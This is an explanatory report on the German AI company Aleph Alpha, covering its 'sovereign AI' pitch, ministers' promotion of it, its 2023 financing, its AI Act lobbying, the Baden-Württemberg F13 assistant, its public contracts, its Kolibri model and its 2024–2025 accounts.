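# Aleph Alpha, the German government and the case for sovereign AI

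## What is Aleph Alpha, and what does it mean by sovereign AI?

Aleph Alpha is a German AI company based in Heidelberg. It develops language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and analyse text (ChatGPT runs on one). It also sells public authorities and large companies software for using such models. Its selling point is "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state or a company can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier or on foreign law. From 2023 German ministers promoted Aleph Alpha as the country's answer to American AI. In 2026 the federal government backed its takeover by Cohere, a Canadian competitor, which raises the question of what "sovereign" had meant.

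### The company since 2019

Jonas Andrulis, formerly of Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, formerly of the consultancy Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. Its first family of language models, Luminous, came out in April 2022 and handled text and images in five languages. ChatGPT followed seven months later, and investors and governments began looking for a European counterpart. In November 2023 Aleph Alpha, which then had around 60 people, announced a financing round of more than $500 million.

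*This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) reports that Luminous went without notable updates while Mistral, a Paris start-up that had also raised a large round (€385 million), released several new models. Aleph Alpha had forecast sales of €5.9 million for 2023, but its actual sales were a little under €1 million.

At the end of August 2024, the company switched to selling PhariaAI, software for building and running AI applications on whichever large language model (LLM) the customer prefers, including those of Aleph Alpha's rivals. According to The Decoder, one component records what a customer's own experts know, and developers use another to turn that knowledge and an existing model into an application. A third runs the finished system and controls who has access, and ordinary employees get a simple interface. Aleph Alpha kept training models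 but stopped trying to outperform OpenAI or Meta. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He cited the cost of computing and the field's consolidation around a few rich firms. People close to the company gave a less flattering account, describing slow decisions and the strain of being a national champion, a company that a government favours as the country's representative in an important industry.

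Andrulis stepped down as co-chief executive in October 2025 and became chairman of the board. According to Aleph Alpha, Reto Spörri and Ilhan Scheer took over running the business, and Scheer became co-chief executive in January 2026. Early that year the new management cut about 50 jobs. The company had employed roughly 200 people in 2024. Aleph Alpha said the cuts would help it concentrate on the areas with the most potential for growth. The agreement with Cohere followed in April.

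### The argument for a supplier the state can control

The case for sovereign AI starts with the information civil servants would enter into it. Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the Public Sector* advertises an assistant for comparing legal texts, analysing employee feedback, preparing politicians' speeches and summarising meeting minutes. An authority that adopts such a tool gives it personal data and information about decisions still being made every working day.

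If a foreign company operates the tool, foreign law may apply to the material. The usual example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid US warrant or order, even if the data are stored abroad. American courts could therefore order an American company to hand over files that a German authority keeps in the company's Frankfurt data centre.

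The dependence is also commercial. A supplier can raise its prices, change its terms, retire a model or leave a market, and an administration that has built its routines around the product has little bargaining power. Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus report in *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe* that Europe bought 80% of its IT infrastructure and technology from non-European providers as of 2025, and argue that market concentration leaves those providers largely free to set prices. Advocates of sovereign AI therefore conclude that the state needs a supplier it can control.

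One of the three writers sits on the Bundesbank's board, one heads the federal cybersecurity agency and one is digital minister of the state of Hesse, so their definition of digital sovereignty is close to official, though it is not the federal government's formal definition. They mean that the state, business and society can build key digital technologies for themselves as well as use them. Scheer describes AI sovereignty similarly in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa, as keeping one's freedom of decision through the ability to develop the technology, and as giving customers control over how they use it.

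Both definitions combine the ability to control an AI system with the ability to build one, but a ministry can have complete control over a system that nobody in the country could have built. The argument about sensitive data and foreign law supports control over the system in use, but it is not enough to show that Germany must also make the model. Köhler-Geib and colleagues do not ask for self-sufficiency. Their list of measures includes one European framework agreement for buying from the big American cloud providers and another for European providers.

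### What "sovereign" can cover

A buyer might want to control several parts of an AI system, and Aleph Alpha's products offer good control over some of them but very little over others.

The location of the data is the easiest part to secure. At the launch, Aleph Alpha said that PhariaAI could run in the customer's own data centre, in a cloud, or in both, in which case sensitive documents stay on site while the cloud handles peaks in demand. The public-sector assistant runs in Germany on STACKIT, the cloud service of the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets and is a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. Companies can also rent PhariaAI on STACKIT under a partnership that Aleph Alpha announced later.

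The CLOUD Act applies according to who operates a data center, not where it is located, so the choice of STACKIT matters more for governing law than the choice of a German city. A German group runs STACKIT, which supports the promise in *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*, from the Schwarz Group's technology arm, Schwarz Digits, that processing stays within European jurisdiction.

Another form of control is holding a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its maker, so this is probably the most valuable form of control for a buyer worried about losing access. Aleph Alpha was late to offer it. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, recalls wanting to list Luminous there and finding plenty of documentation but no model. With PhariaAI, the company did publish the weights of two small models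 called Pharia-1, but only for non-commercial research and education.

PhariaAI's claim is strongest on the ability to switch supplier. Aleph Alpha promised no lock-in and a free choice between commercial and open models, but this promise covers only the models. A customer that has built dozens of applications with Pharia's tools would presumably need to do a lot of work to move them elsewhere.

Aleph Alpha can offer very little independence in chips. It trained its newest model, Kolibri, on 768 processors from Nvidia (Kumar, 2026, *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*), and an earlier model design that it promoted for unusual alphabets and specialist vocabulary relied on chips from AMD. Both suppliers are American. The problem is not unique to Aleph Alpha. Köhler-Geib and colleagues expect no government to achieve a fully independent chip supply chain, even in the long term, and recommend bargaining for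 guaranteed deliveries.

For years, ownership was the simplest part of Aleph Alpha's pitch. Andrulis told The Decoder in 2024 that it was the only European start-up whose investors imposed no strategic restrictions. He said potential investors had sometimes demanded limits on customers' choice of hardware, and the company had not wanted to compromise on that. The takeover by Cohere means Aleph Alpha can no longer claim German ownership, or at least makes that claim much harder.

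### Does control require a German model?

Much of this control is available without a model from Aleph Alpha. Since April 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia's science ministry has funded a chatbot service for universities in the state. TU Dortmund's *„Inferenz NRW“ ist gestartet* presents the service as sovereign AI, and its models include ones from Mistral, OpenAI and Alibaba. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a German university runs OpenAI's model on its own machines, no data goes to OpenAI, so an American warrant served on OpenAI would not yield the university's data. In 2024 F13, Baden-Württemberg's assistant for public employees, which Aleph Alpha helped to develop, already ran partly on a Mistral model.

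PhariaAI is based on the same observation, since its customers can pick other companies' models. Andrulis's remark about European models was about revenue and does not settle the question of sovereignty. A state could have good reasons to want a domestic model that private customers will not pay for, but the state would then have to pay for it, and the argument would become one about public spending.

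Aleph Alpha's backers reply that regulated customers have different needs. Ludwig Ensthaler, whose firm 468 Capital was the company's first investor, told Bergen that German businesses have to satisfy particular privacy and regulatory requirements and that Aleph Alpha is "best positioned to cater to those needs". He has a financial interest in saying so, but the needs are real. An authority may have to show how an AI system contributed to a decision. It also needs certificates, and the public-sector assistant has several, which cover hosting that meets C5, the German government's security standard for cloud services, and compliance with the federal rules on accessibility for disabled users.

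Most of these are properties of the software and the hosting, so they remain when the customer changes the underlying model. They are a reason to choose a careful supplier, but they don't require a German model. The case for a German-made model has to rest on the two things that do depend on the model itself: whether its maker respected copyright and privacy law in collecting the training data, and how good its German is.

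Another reply concerns future models. Downloaded weights can be used indefinitely, but they go out of date, so a country that only downloads models depends on foreign companies continuing to publish them. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Kolibri and Europe’s Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*, argues that the lasting product of a release is the ability to make another, and notes that Aleph Alpha says it went from a 30-billion-parameter forerunner to Kolibri in about three months. Jörg Bienert of the Center for Sovereign AI makes a related point in Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, saying that whoever controls the basic models controls a central part of the value that the economy will create with them. This seems a better argument than the one from compliance, because it addresses the ability to develop, as the official definition does. But it is not specific to Aleph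 Alpha, since Bienert was speaking for Soofi S, an open German and English model from a consortium of research institutes and start-ups.

### Kolibri, the pitch in its current form

Aleph Alpha released Kolibri (German for hummingbird) on 3 October 2026, the Day of German Unity. It works in German and English and has 78.1 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Only 3.46 billion of them are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Kumar, each of the model's 50 layers contains 384 small sub-networks, or "experts", and a router sends every token to six of them, plus one that all tokens pass through. Kolibri therefore needs only as much computation as a small model, but as much memory as a large one, about 78 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip. The weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run them, change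 them and sell products based on them. Aleph Alpha keeps the rights to its training code.

The launch post, as Kumar quotes it, uses "sovereign" in two senses. The first concerns the model's origin: Aleph Alpha developed it in Germany, trained it there and in Finland, and says that it followed German and EU law and was under "no foreign control". The second is that customers can run the model on their own servers and inherit the maker's legal compliance. The claim of no foreign control was bold, because Aleph Alpha had signed its agreement with Cohere the month before. The company also used foreign models to help prepare the training data. It used Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English web text, a Mistral model to do the same for German, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label examples for the quality filters. It then filtered the data for political bias that such models might have introduced.

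TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) summarises the company's own tests, in which Kolibri scored 75.5 overall in English and 70.8 in German. It did very well in competition mathematics (96.9 on the AIME 2025 papers) and programming (85.9 on LiveCodeBench). The company also trained it to withhold an answer when the evidence is missing. On one test of factual knowledge, it avoided a wrong answer on 44% of the items, against 14.8% for its predecessor. This may matter more than mathematics to an authority that searches its own files. German text also takes less computation to process, because Kolibri needs 11.2% fewer tokens for it than GPT-5's vocabulary does, according to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report.

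Kolibri compares less well with other open models. Le Fil IA gives Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B overall scores of 80.2 in English and 79.9 in German. Kolibri is about five points behind in English and nine in German, the language that was supposed to be its advantage. Qwen uses about eight times as many active parameters per token, so Kolibri should be considerably cheaper to run for many users at once. On a test of tool calling, which requires the model to operate other software correctly, Kolibri scored 61.4 and a Qwen model with a similar number of active parameters scored 70.5. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) likewise says that the model is not the best open-weight reasoning model and that its appeal lies in German, European law and efficiency.

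Two much larger models came out in the same week. *Mistral Large 4 vs Kolibri vs Beam* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares the three; the hardware figures for the larger two are Aleinikov's estimates.

| | Kolibri | Beam | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Reflection AI (US) | Mistral (France) |
| Parameters, total | 78 billion | 501 billion | about 1,050 billion |
| Parameters, active per token | 3.5 billion | 23 billion | 52 billion |
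| Nvidia B200 chips needed | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.5 | 36.2 | 35.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 68.3 | 79.3 | 81.3 |

Kolibri is well behind on both tests, as expected for its size, though it scored about the same as Beam on a simulation of banking customer service (38.1 against 38.0). It was also the only one of the three that customers could download when Aleinikov wrote on 12 October. He adds that a copy under the Apache licence stays usable whoever owns Aleph Alpha, but a new owner can change the support and decide about future versions.

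## How did ministers come to promote Aleph Alpha?

### Why attention settled on one company

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Germany's economy ministry, then called BMWK, could point to very few domestic AI companies. In a briefing that the freedom-of-information portal FragDenStaat later published, its officials counted 73% of the large AI models since 2017 as American and 15% as Chinese, and noted a $10 billion investment by Microsoft. They called the German and European share very small and gave one example, the €28 million in venture capital that Aleph Alpha had raised.

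Ministers had hardly any alternative to Aleph Alpha. Its Luminous model was older than ChatGPT, and Mistral did not exist until April 2023. In his written statement for a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis said that Aleph Alpha was the only European supplier of base models of comparable size. He was promoting his own firm, but it had so few competitors that the claim was plausible. The company also sold to public authorities and businesses instead of consumers, so a minister could present it as help for German industry and for a slow bureaucracy.

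The ministry had its own reasons to look for such a company. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, cites an internal memo from April 2023 that recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because AI was getting so much media coverage. In another paper, the BMWK planned a roundtable with senior managers from ten of Germany's largest listed companies and a few start-ups, and suggested Merantix Momentum, Lengoo and Aleph Alpha as the start-ups.

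"That attention needed a target," the investor Ludwig Ensthaler later told Bergen, and Aleph Alpha was it. In his account, the demand for a German AI company came first and had little to do with Aleph Alpha's results. The ministry's papers fit that order of events.

### Meetings and praise in 2023

In his May statement, Andrulis asked for customers more than for subsidies. He wanted leading industrial companies and the public administration to adopt generative AI quickly and with European suppliers. He wrote that public-private partnerships could help in places but could not match the sums going to OpenAI.

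Aleph Alpha was a small start-up, but it met ministers and state secretaries (the officials directly below ministers) 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The company met Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, among others. Corporate Europe Observatory opposes this kind of access, but Bergen also describes frequent meetings with Scholz.

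The best-known invitation came at the end of August, when Andrulis joined the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, the government's guest house outside Berlin, and met all the ministers. *AI bosses called in to speed up German bureaucracy* (Stickings, 2023) reported that Germany was looking to AI "made in Europe" to speed up its administration. Scholz said the technology had "great potential" in the country, but his remark was about AI in general and did not commit the government to anything specific.

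Habeck went further in October, at a public talk with Andrulis in Berlin. WirtschaftsMagazin (2023), a supplement of the Heidelberg newspaper Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung, quotes him saying "Wir brauchen mehr Aleph Alphas" ("We need more Aleph Alphas"). He argued that Europe needed AI that reflected its own values, culture and languages, and that building and keeping such companies was a high priority. He also promised Andrulis support, but the article mentions no sum, programme or order.

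On the same occasion, Andrulis warned against heavy regulation. He said that if Europeans spent their energy on compliance, they would be so far behind within two years that they could only be customers of American models. He was modest about his own prospects, saying that partnerships with companies such as SAP and Bosch would let Aleph Alpha fight to stay in the top league and keep it from becoming dependent on a larger firm.

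### The financing of November 2023

On 6 November, Habeck stood beside Andrulis in Baden-Württemberg's Berlin office to announce the funding round of more than $500 million. The photograph issued with Aleph Alpha's (2023) press release also shows Florian Stegmann, the head of the state's chancellery, among managers from Bosch, SAP and Schwarz Digits. Aleph Alpha named seven new investors. The lead investors were Bosch's venture arm, the Schwarz Group and the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), an AI centre in Heilbronn supported by the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The other four were SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the consultancy Christ&Company and the investment arm of the publisher Burda.

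Habeck called the company an "incredible success story" and said that Europe must now "really step on the gas", according to *Half a billion for AI start-up Aleph Alpha*, a dpa report in Aussiedlerbote. The report said the money should enable Aleph Alpha to compete with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

His most quoted remarks on the subject also come from this event. The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023), published the following day, reports him as saying that having "our own sovereignty in the AI sector" was extremely important. He added that even the best rules would be of little use to Europe if it had no AI companies of its own. He was speaking at a press conference about a private company's investors while the EU was negotiating its AI law, so this second remark was both praise for the company and an argument about the law. Andrulis made much the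 same point there, saying, "We also need a few more field players, not just referees."

The headline figure was misleading, although the release contained hints. Aleph Alpha wrote that the total included a substantial investment in applied research by Ipai, and licences that the corporate investors had bought in advance, but gave no amounts. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023) relayed a report from the business newspaper Handelsblatt that put the total at €466 million and said a large part would come from the Heilbronn park. The full structure became clear only later, and Bergen gives the breakdown. The last amount below is the €466 million minus the other two.

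| Part of the total | Amount | Share | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter Schwarz Foundation | €300 million | 64% | A research grant over ten years |
| Equity | €110 million | 24% | Money in return for shares |
| Revenue guarantees | about €56 million | 12% | Sales that investors promised |

Less than a quarter of the total was therefore equity. Other reports from that week put the total between €460 million and €486 million, which changes the equity share by only about a percentage point. The grant averages €30 million a year and pays for research, so Aleph Alpha could not simply spend it on a sales force or a consumer product. The guarantees were future revenue, which most start-ups would not count as money raised.

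All of the money was private, from companies and from a foundation that a retail billionaire had set up. The federal government contributed none of it, although Habeck's presence made the announcement look like a national event.

Aleph Alpha never disclosed a valuation, and some outsiders asked whether it was using a large total to look bigger than it was. Andre Retterath, who chaired its board, told Bergen that the unusual structure made a valuation hard to calculate, and called the deal "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI. That could well be true for the existing shareholders, since a grant brings in money without diluting their stakes. But the deal left Aleph Alpha with much less money to spend freely than the headline total implied.

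Four days after the announcement, Andrulis was speaking of a danger to his company. AFP's *German AI startup, hope of Europe, cites 'existential danger'* (2023) quotes him as telling Handelsblatt that he had recognised it when he learned that OpenAI had received another 13 billion. He called European technological sovereignty a mission "against the odds".

### The digital summits and the AI Act

The government's digital summit opened in Jena two weeks later, on 20 November. More than 1,000 experts attended, according to BMWK (2023). BMWK's *Programm Digital-Gipfel 2023* (2023) lists no speaker from Aleph Alpha, even in the session on generative AI and the future of the German economy. Scholz spoke with Nicole Büttner of Merantix Momentum and Ralf Wintergerst of the industry association Bitkom. Habeck discussed AI and ethics with Büttner, two representatives of civil society and the head of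 nyonic, another start-up. The programme does not show who was in the audience, but the government clearly gave other AI companies a platform too.

Regulation dominated the debate. In Aussiedlerbote's *Digital summit*, another dpa report, Habeck warned that overregulation would leave Europe with the best traffic rules and no traffic. He and Wissing opposed restrictions on the underlying technology, and Habeck compared it to electricity, which can power an electric chair or a medical device. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch disagreed. In Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*, he cited a study that found a lot of nonsense in chatbots' answers about the recent elections in Hesse and Bavaria. He said companies had already put those systems on the market and self-regulation would not solve the problem.

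In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, the government took a position that Aleph Alpha had asked for. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In May, Andrulis had objected to the draft's demands for technical documentation, a public summary of copyrighted training data, and proof that developers had reduced foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy. He wrote that a small company could not estimate the cost. In lobby papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should cover applications of AI but not the models themselves. A joint paper by Germany, France and Italy, which became public on the summit's first day, made the same distinction and proposed what German AI Association (2023) calls "mandatory self-regulation" for model developers. Verfassungsblog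 (2023), a legal blog, attributes this position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The supporting evidence is the 12 meetings, the similarity between the lobby papers and the government's argument, and the company's August entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2023), which lists the AI Act as a subject and the Chancellery and ministries as contacts. This proves access and agreement, but not that the company changed the government's mind. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also lobbying, and Habeck's industrial policy favoured the same position. Germany got only part of what it wanted, because the December compromise kept binding transparency rules for general-purpose models and added stricter duties for those trained with the most computing power. Clark (2024) reported that Andrulis called the result "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse".

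Aleph Alpha took part in the next summit, in Frankfurt in October 2024, as a partner in another group's project. Schwarz Digits and the railway company Deutsche Bahn launched DataHub Europe, a platform that collects data from industry and publishers for training AI models. *Sovereign platform*, a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists Aleph Alpha among the platform and AI partners. The companies showed Scholz a tool for writing audit reports, which Deutsche Bahn and the Schwarz Group were testing. Wissing said the platform closed "a crucial gap" and hoped more partners would join. Habeck wanted a significant part of the AI value chain to be in Germany. Deutsche Bahn's trial was a practical step by a state-owned company, but neither minister announced federal money or an order for Aleph Alpha.

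### What champion status did to the company

A start-up that sells to cautious authorities gains a lot when the economy minister praises it in public, because few of its buyers can judge a language model for themselves. The gain is hard to measure, however. Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover and told readers that all of Europe should hope for his success. By September 2024, Aleph Alpha had 30 to 40 customers.

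It is less clear that political support brought in the investors. Andrulis said at the November press conference that Aleph Alpha had already worked with all of them, according to The Next Web. Ministers may have made them more willing to invest, or to do so publicly. But investors everywhere were looking for AI companies in 2023, so some of this money would probably have come anyway.

People familiar with the plans told Bergen that Aleph Alpha turned down a financing offer from the American chipmaker Intel to concentrate on domestic investors. Andrulis would not comment on Intel, but said that he preferred a deal without any obligation to buy computing resources from investors, and that the round was oversubscribed. Both explanations may be true. The company did not exclude American investors altogether, since it accepted a small contribution from Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

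Two people who had worked there also said that Andrulis focused sales on German businesses and agencies, although some colleagues were pushing to expand abroad. Germany accounted for 90 to 95% of the company's business in 2024. The market research firm IDC expected the German-speaking countries to make up less than a third of European spending on computing and software by 2026, so Aleph Alpha was leaving most of the European market to others. Thomas Odenwald, who spent four months as a vice president at the company, said that many German firms show little aptitude for risk or quick decisions, which made the market slow. Andrulis replied that expansion was on the company's road map, but "we cannot disappoint our German partners".

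Expectations also hurt the company. Ensthaler was impressed by its progress but reacted to the Handelsblatt cover by asking, "Is this a joke?" Insiders said the months around the financing were turbulent and the leadership argued over whether to launch a chatbot and whether to go abroad. Some said that investors had considered replacing Andrulis, which Retterath denied on behalf of the directors. German newspapers then reported product delays, customer complaints and the departure of senior staff, although troubles like these would ordinarily have stayed private at a company with so little revenue.

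Andrulis admitted to Bergen that "of course" he thought the company should be moving faster, but said it was ahead of its rivals in working out how to make money from generative AI. A spokesperson forecast revenue in the tens of millions of euros for 2024. Adrian Locher of the Berlin venture capital firm Merantix thought Aleph Alpha could succeed with specialised applications and did not have to be the "OpenAI of Europe". That standard was sensible, but politicians and newspapers had set a different one in 2023. heise online's *A political marriage?*, written when Wissing's successor Karsten Wildberger was backing the merger with Cohere, says Aleph Alpha failed to meet expectations because of overwhelming American competition.

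American competition cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral faced it too. Mistral was also a national champion, with a former French state secretary as its main lobbyist and an invitation to dine with President Macron. Yet in February 2024 it took €15 million from Microsoft and agreed to distribute its models through Microsoft's servers. It lost some goodwill as a result, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying on the AI Act. But the French example suggests that political favour did not by itself oblige a company to concentrate on its home country. Aleph Alpha's concentration on Germany was largely its own choice, though German shareholders and customers and a minister's praise must have made it harder to reverse.

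## What public money and contracts did Aleph Alpha get?

Aleph Alpha declared no public grants above €10,000 for any year from 2023 to 2025, although the economy minister's appearance at its funding announcement could give the impression that the German state was funding it. The best-documented public project, Baden-Württemberg's assistant F13, cost about €2 million to develop in 2024 and 2025, and Aleph Alpha received an undisclosed part of that.

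A public grant is money that the state gives for a purpose such as research, without buying anything. Under a public contract, an authority pays for a product or service, and large contracts normally go through a competition. The €300 million from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation was a private grant. A minister's endorsement involves no payment, although it may help a company win contracts later.

### Grants and the lobby register

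Companies that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government must declare in the lobby register what they spend on lobbying and what grants they receive. Aleph Alpha registered in August 2023, two weeks before the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg. Its first entry listed the EU's AI Act and the federal AI strategy as one subject and support for start-ups as another. The company was evidently interested in public support, although Andrulis had told the Bundestag in May that he wanted customers more than subsidies.

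Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) gives the figures for 2023, the January 2026 version gives those for 2024, and the July 2026 version gives those for 2025.

| Financial year | Lobbying cost | Lobbying staff (full-time equivalent) | Public grants above €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €30,001–40,000 | 0.35 | None |
| 2024 | €30,001–40,000 | 0.35 | None |
| 2025 | €50,001–60,000 | 0.50 | None |

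These sums are small. About a third of one staff position was enough for Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in 2023, perhaps because the ministries were already looking for a German AI company.

Aleph Alpha soon dropped start-up support from its list of subjects. By July 2026 it listed four, all about regulation. It wanted a workable German law to implement the AI Act, little bureaucracy in applying both that Act and the EU's data protection rules, and a reading of copyright law that leaves room for new technology. The register covers specific plans for legislation, so talks about an order or a takeover might not appear there.

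The register has other gaps. It covers grants but not what authorities pay for software. Its lobbying totals cover only the federal level, so they leave out Aleph Alpha's contacts with the government in Stuttgart. They also leave out anything that shareholders such as SAP or the Schwarz Group did on their own account. The declarations start with 2023, so they would not show a partner's share of the 2022 funding for OpenGPT-X, a German language-model research consortium that began that year with money from the economy ministry. However, a direct grant of more than €10,000 to Aleph Alpha in 2023 or later would contradict what the company declared.

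Some public money went to Ipai, an institution close to Aleph Alpha and one of its lead investors in 2023. Baden-Württemberg has promised Ipai up to €50 million, which the state cabinet approved in July 2021. According to the state government's July 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, published as *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026), the state essentially pays for buildings, and the Schwarz foundation and the Schwarz Group have to put in at least as much. The state does not fund Ipai's operations, apart from about €325,000 for a project to bring more women into AI. By this account, the research money that Ipai promised to Aleph Alpha did not come from the state.

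### F13, from joint project to separate ways

Baden-Württemberg's innovation lab, InnoLab_bw, presented F13 in May 2023. *Integration of artificial intelligence in the administration of Baden-Württemberg* (Nemitz, 2023) describes it as a text assistant based on generative AI that should reduce the workload of state employees. The lab belongs to the state ministry, the head of government's office. Florian Stegmann, who ran that office, was a customer of Aleph Alpha and also one of its most visible supporters, later appearing in the photograph of its investors.

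A new version of F13 went live in July 2024. According to Aleph Alpha (2024), the state implemented it with the company, the consultancy PD, the state's IT agency BITBW and the Schwarz Group's STACKIT. Aleph Alpha said Baden-Württemberg was the first German state to offer its employees AI tools in its own data centre. Stegmann called F13 "a wake-up call" and said it had inspired other projects in the administration. The deputy prime minister, Thomas Strobl, said it would keep the state independent in the digital world. But part of F13 ran on a model from the French company Mistral that year, so it did not rely on German models alone.

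Aleph Alpha then left the project. A note the company later added to its press release says the partners finished the prototype together and "decided to go different ways". InnoLab_bw has continued F13 as open-source software. Aleph Alpha built a separate product, the Pharia Government Assistant, on PhariaAI and can sell it to any authority.

The break makes F13 a useful test of the sovereignty argument, because an administration that depends on a supplier is in trouble when the supplier leaves. Baden-Württemberg apparently avoided that trouble. It now develops F13 with other public bodies, sharing the work through OpenCode, a platform run by the federal Centre for Digital Sovereignty. In its answer to the Landtag, the state government lists independence from suppliers among F13's main advantages. This is a good result for the state, but it weakens the case that the state needed a particular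 German company.

In the same answer, the government gave the costs, which Emil Sänze, a state legislator for the far-right AfD, had asked about. Development cost €755,000 in 2024 and €1.212 million in 2025, and the state had booked nothing for 2026 by July. The government did not name the recipients, citing data protection and confidentiality agreements. Neither its answer nor Aleph Alpha's press release mentions a tender.

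The government did publish what the lab spent on outside services by type, which allows a rough estimate of Aleph Alpha's share:

- In 2023, the year of the prototype, the lab recorded no development work at all under this heading. Any payment to Aleph Alpha must have come from another budget or gone through BITBW.
- In 2024 development work made up €831,000 of the €869,000 total. Private developers, including Aleph Alpha, could have earned most of F13's €755,000.
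- In 2025 development work fell to €299,000, while services from BITBW came to €1.64 million. Most of that year's F13 money therefore seems to have stayed with the state's own agency.

Unless BITBW passed large sums on to contractors, Aleph Alpha can hardly have earned much more than €1 million from F13's development in those two years, and it may have earned far less.

The government also argues that F13 is economical. It says the usual commercial product would cost about €26 a month per workplace, or €1.339 million a month for the administration's roughly 51,500 computer workplaces. Two years of F13's development cost less than two months of such licences. But this comparison overstates F13's advantage, because it leaves out the cost of running F13 and assumes that every workplace would need a licence at the normal price. The government also says that most of the administration could not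 use commercial cloud services anyway, because officials may not send them sensitive data. If so, much of the claimed saving is on licences that the state could not have used.

F13 is used throughout the state administration, by teachers and by the police, but the government did not say how many people use it. The 51,500 workplaces are at best the number of people in the administration who could open it. When Sänze asked about the state's experience with F13, the government listed F13's legal and technical advantages but cited no evaluation. F13 was built to save officials time, but after three years there is no public evidence on whether it does.

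### Federal contracts and the GovTech platform

The July 2024 launch was supposed to take F13 beyond Baden-Württemberg. GovTech Campus Deutschland, an association that brings public authorities together with technology suppliers, announced that authorities throughout Germany would be able to use F13's functions from September, with STACKIT hosting them and Aleph Alpha supplying the technology. The announcement included no price and no names of authorities outside Baden-Württemberg that had placed an order. The launch opened a sales channel that could have become valuable, but it was not a contract of any known size.

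The largest federal order in this field went to other companies. In May 2026 the digital ministry (BMDS) chose Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems and the IT company SVA to supply a sovereign AI cloud, a platform on which federal authorities can build and run AI applications. *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026) reconstructs the award from EU procurement notices. Eleven bidders applied to take part and six made offers. The contract runs for up to four years and has a ceiling of €249.6 million before tax. Spread evenly over four years, the ceiling would come to about €62 million a year, 1.5 times Aleph Alpha's sales in 2025.

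The official notice does not list Aleph Alpha as a winner, although a platform for AI applications is close to what the company sells. Aleph Alpha may still get some of the work, since the notice describes the subcontractors as not yet known. STACKIT says it supplies the infrastructure for SVA's group, so Aleph Alpha's shareholder, the Schwarz Group, expects to benefit. The ceiling limits what the ministry may order, and actual orders could be much smaller.

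A second contract of almost the same size shows how loosely public buyers apply the idea of sovereignty. In April 2026, GovTech Platforms, a subsidiary of the association GovTech Deutschland, chose the IT company Bechtle to run a portal through which its projects order cloud services. The contract is worth up to €250 million. The digital ministry is a member of the association. According to Cornelißen, the portal offers STACKIT, but also Amazon, Google and Microsoft. GovTech Platforms also gave the Karlsruhe company Codesphere a contract worth up to €30.8 million for software that runs applications across several clouds. Codesphere never had as much ministerial support as Aleph Alpha, and its contract is far easier to document.

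Published award notices show the main contractor and a maximum value, so a software company that works under a large IT group can earn public money without appearing in them. The notices alone therefore can't establish Aleph Alpha's total income from the state, and a lack of them would not prove that it had little public business.

### Sales, and who was buying

Aleph Alpha's accounts do not divide sales between public and private buyers, so they do not show how much of its revenue came from the state. They do show that the business grew quickly after 2023, when it sold less than €1 million. The company had promised revenue in the tens of millions for 2024, and it met that target. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are in its *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the group accounts that it filed with the lobby register.

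| Million euros | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Other operating income | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Staff costs | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Services bought from others | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Loss for the year | 2.1 | 34.1 |
| Cash in the bank at year end | 92.8 | 67.8 |

Sales rose by a third in 2025, but the loss was 16 times as large as the year before. Staff costs more than doubled, rising by €19 million. The company also lost almost all of its other operating income, which comes from outside its normal business. That income had made the 2024 result look healthier than the business was. By the end of 2025, accumulated losses had reached €65.8 million, up from €29.6 million two years earlier.

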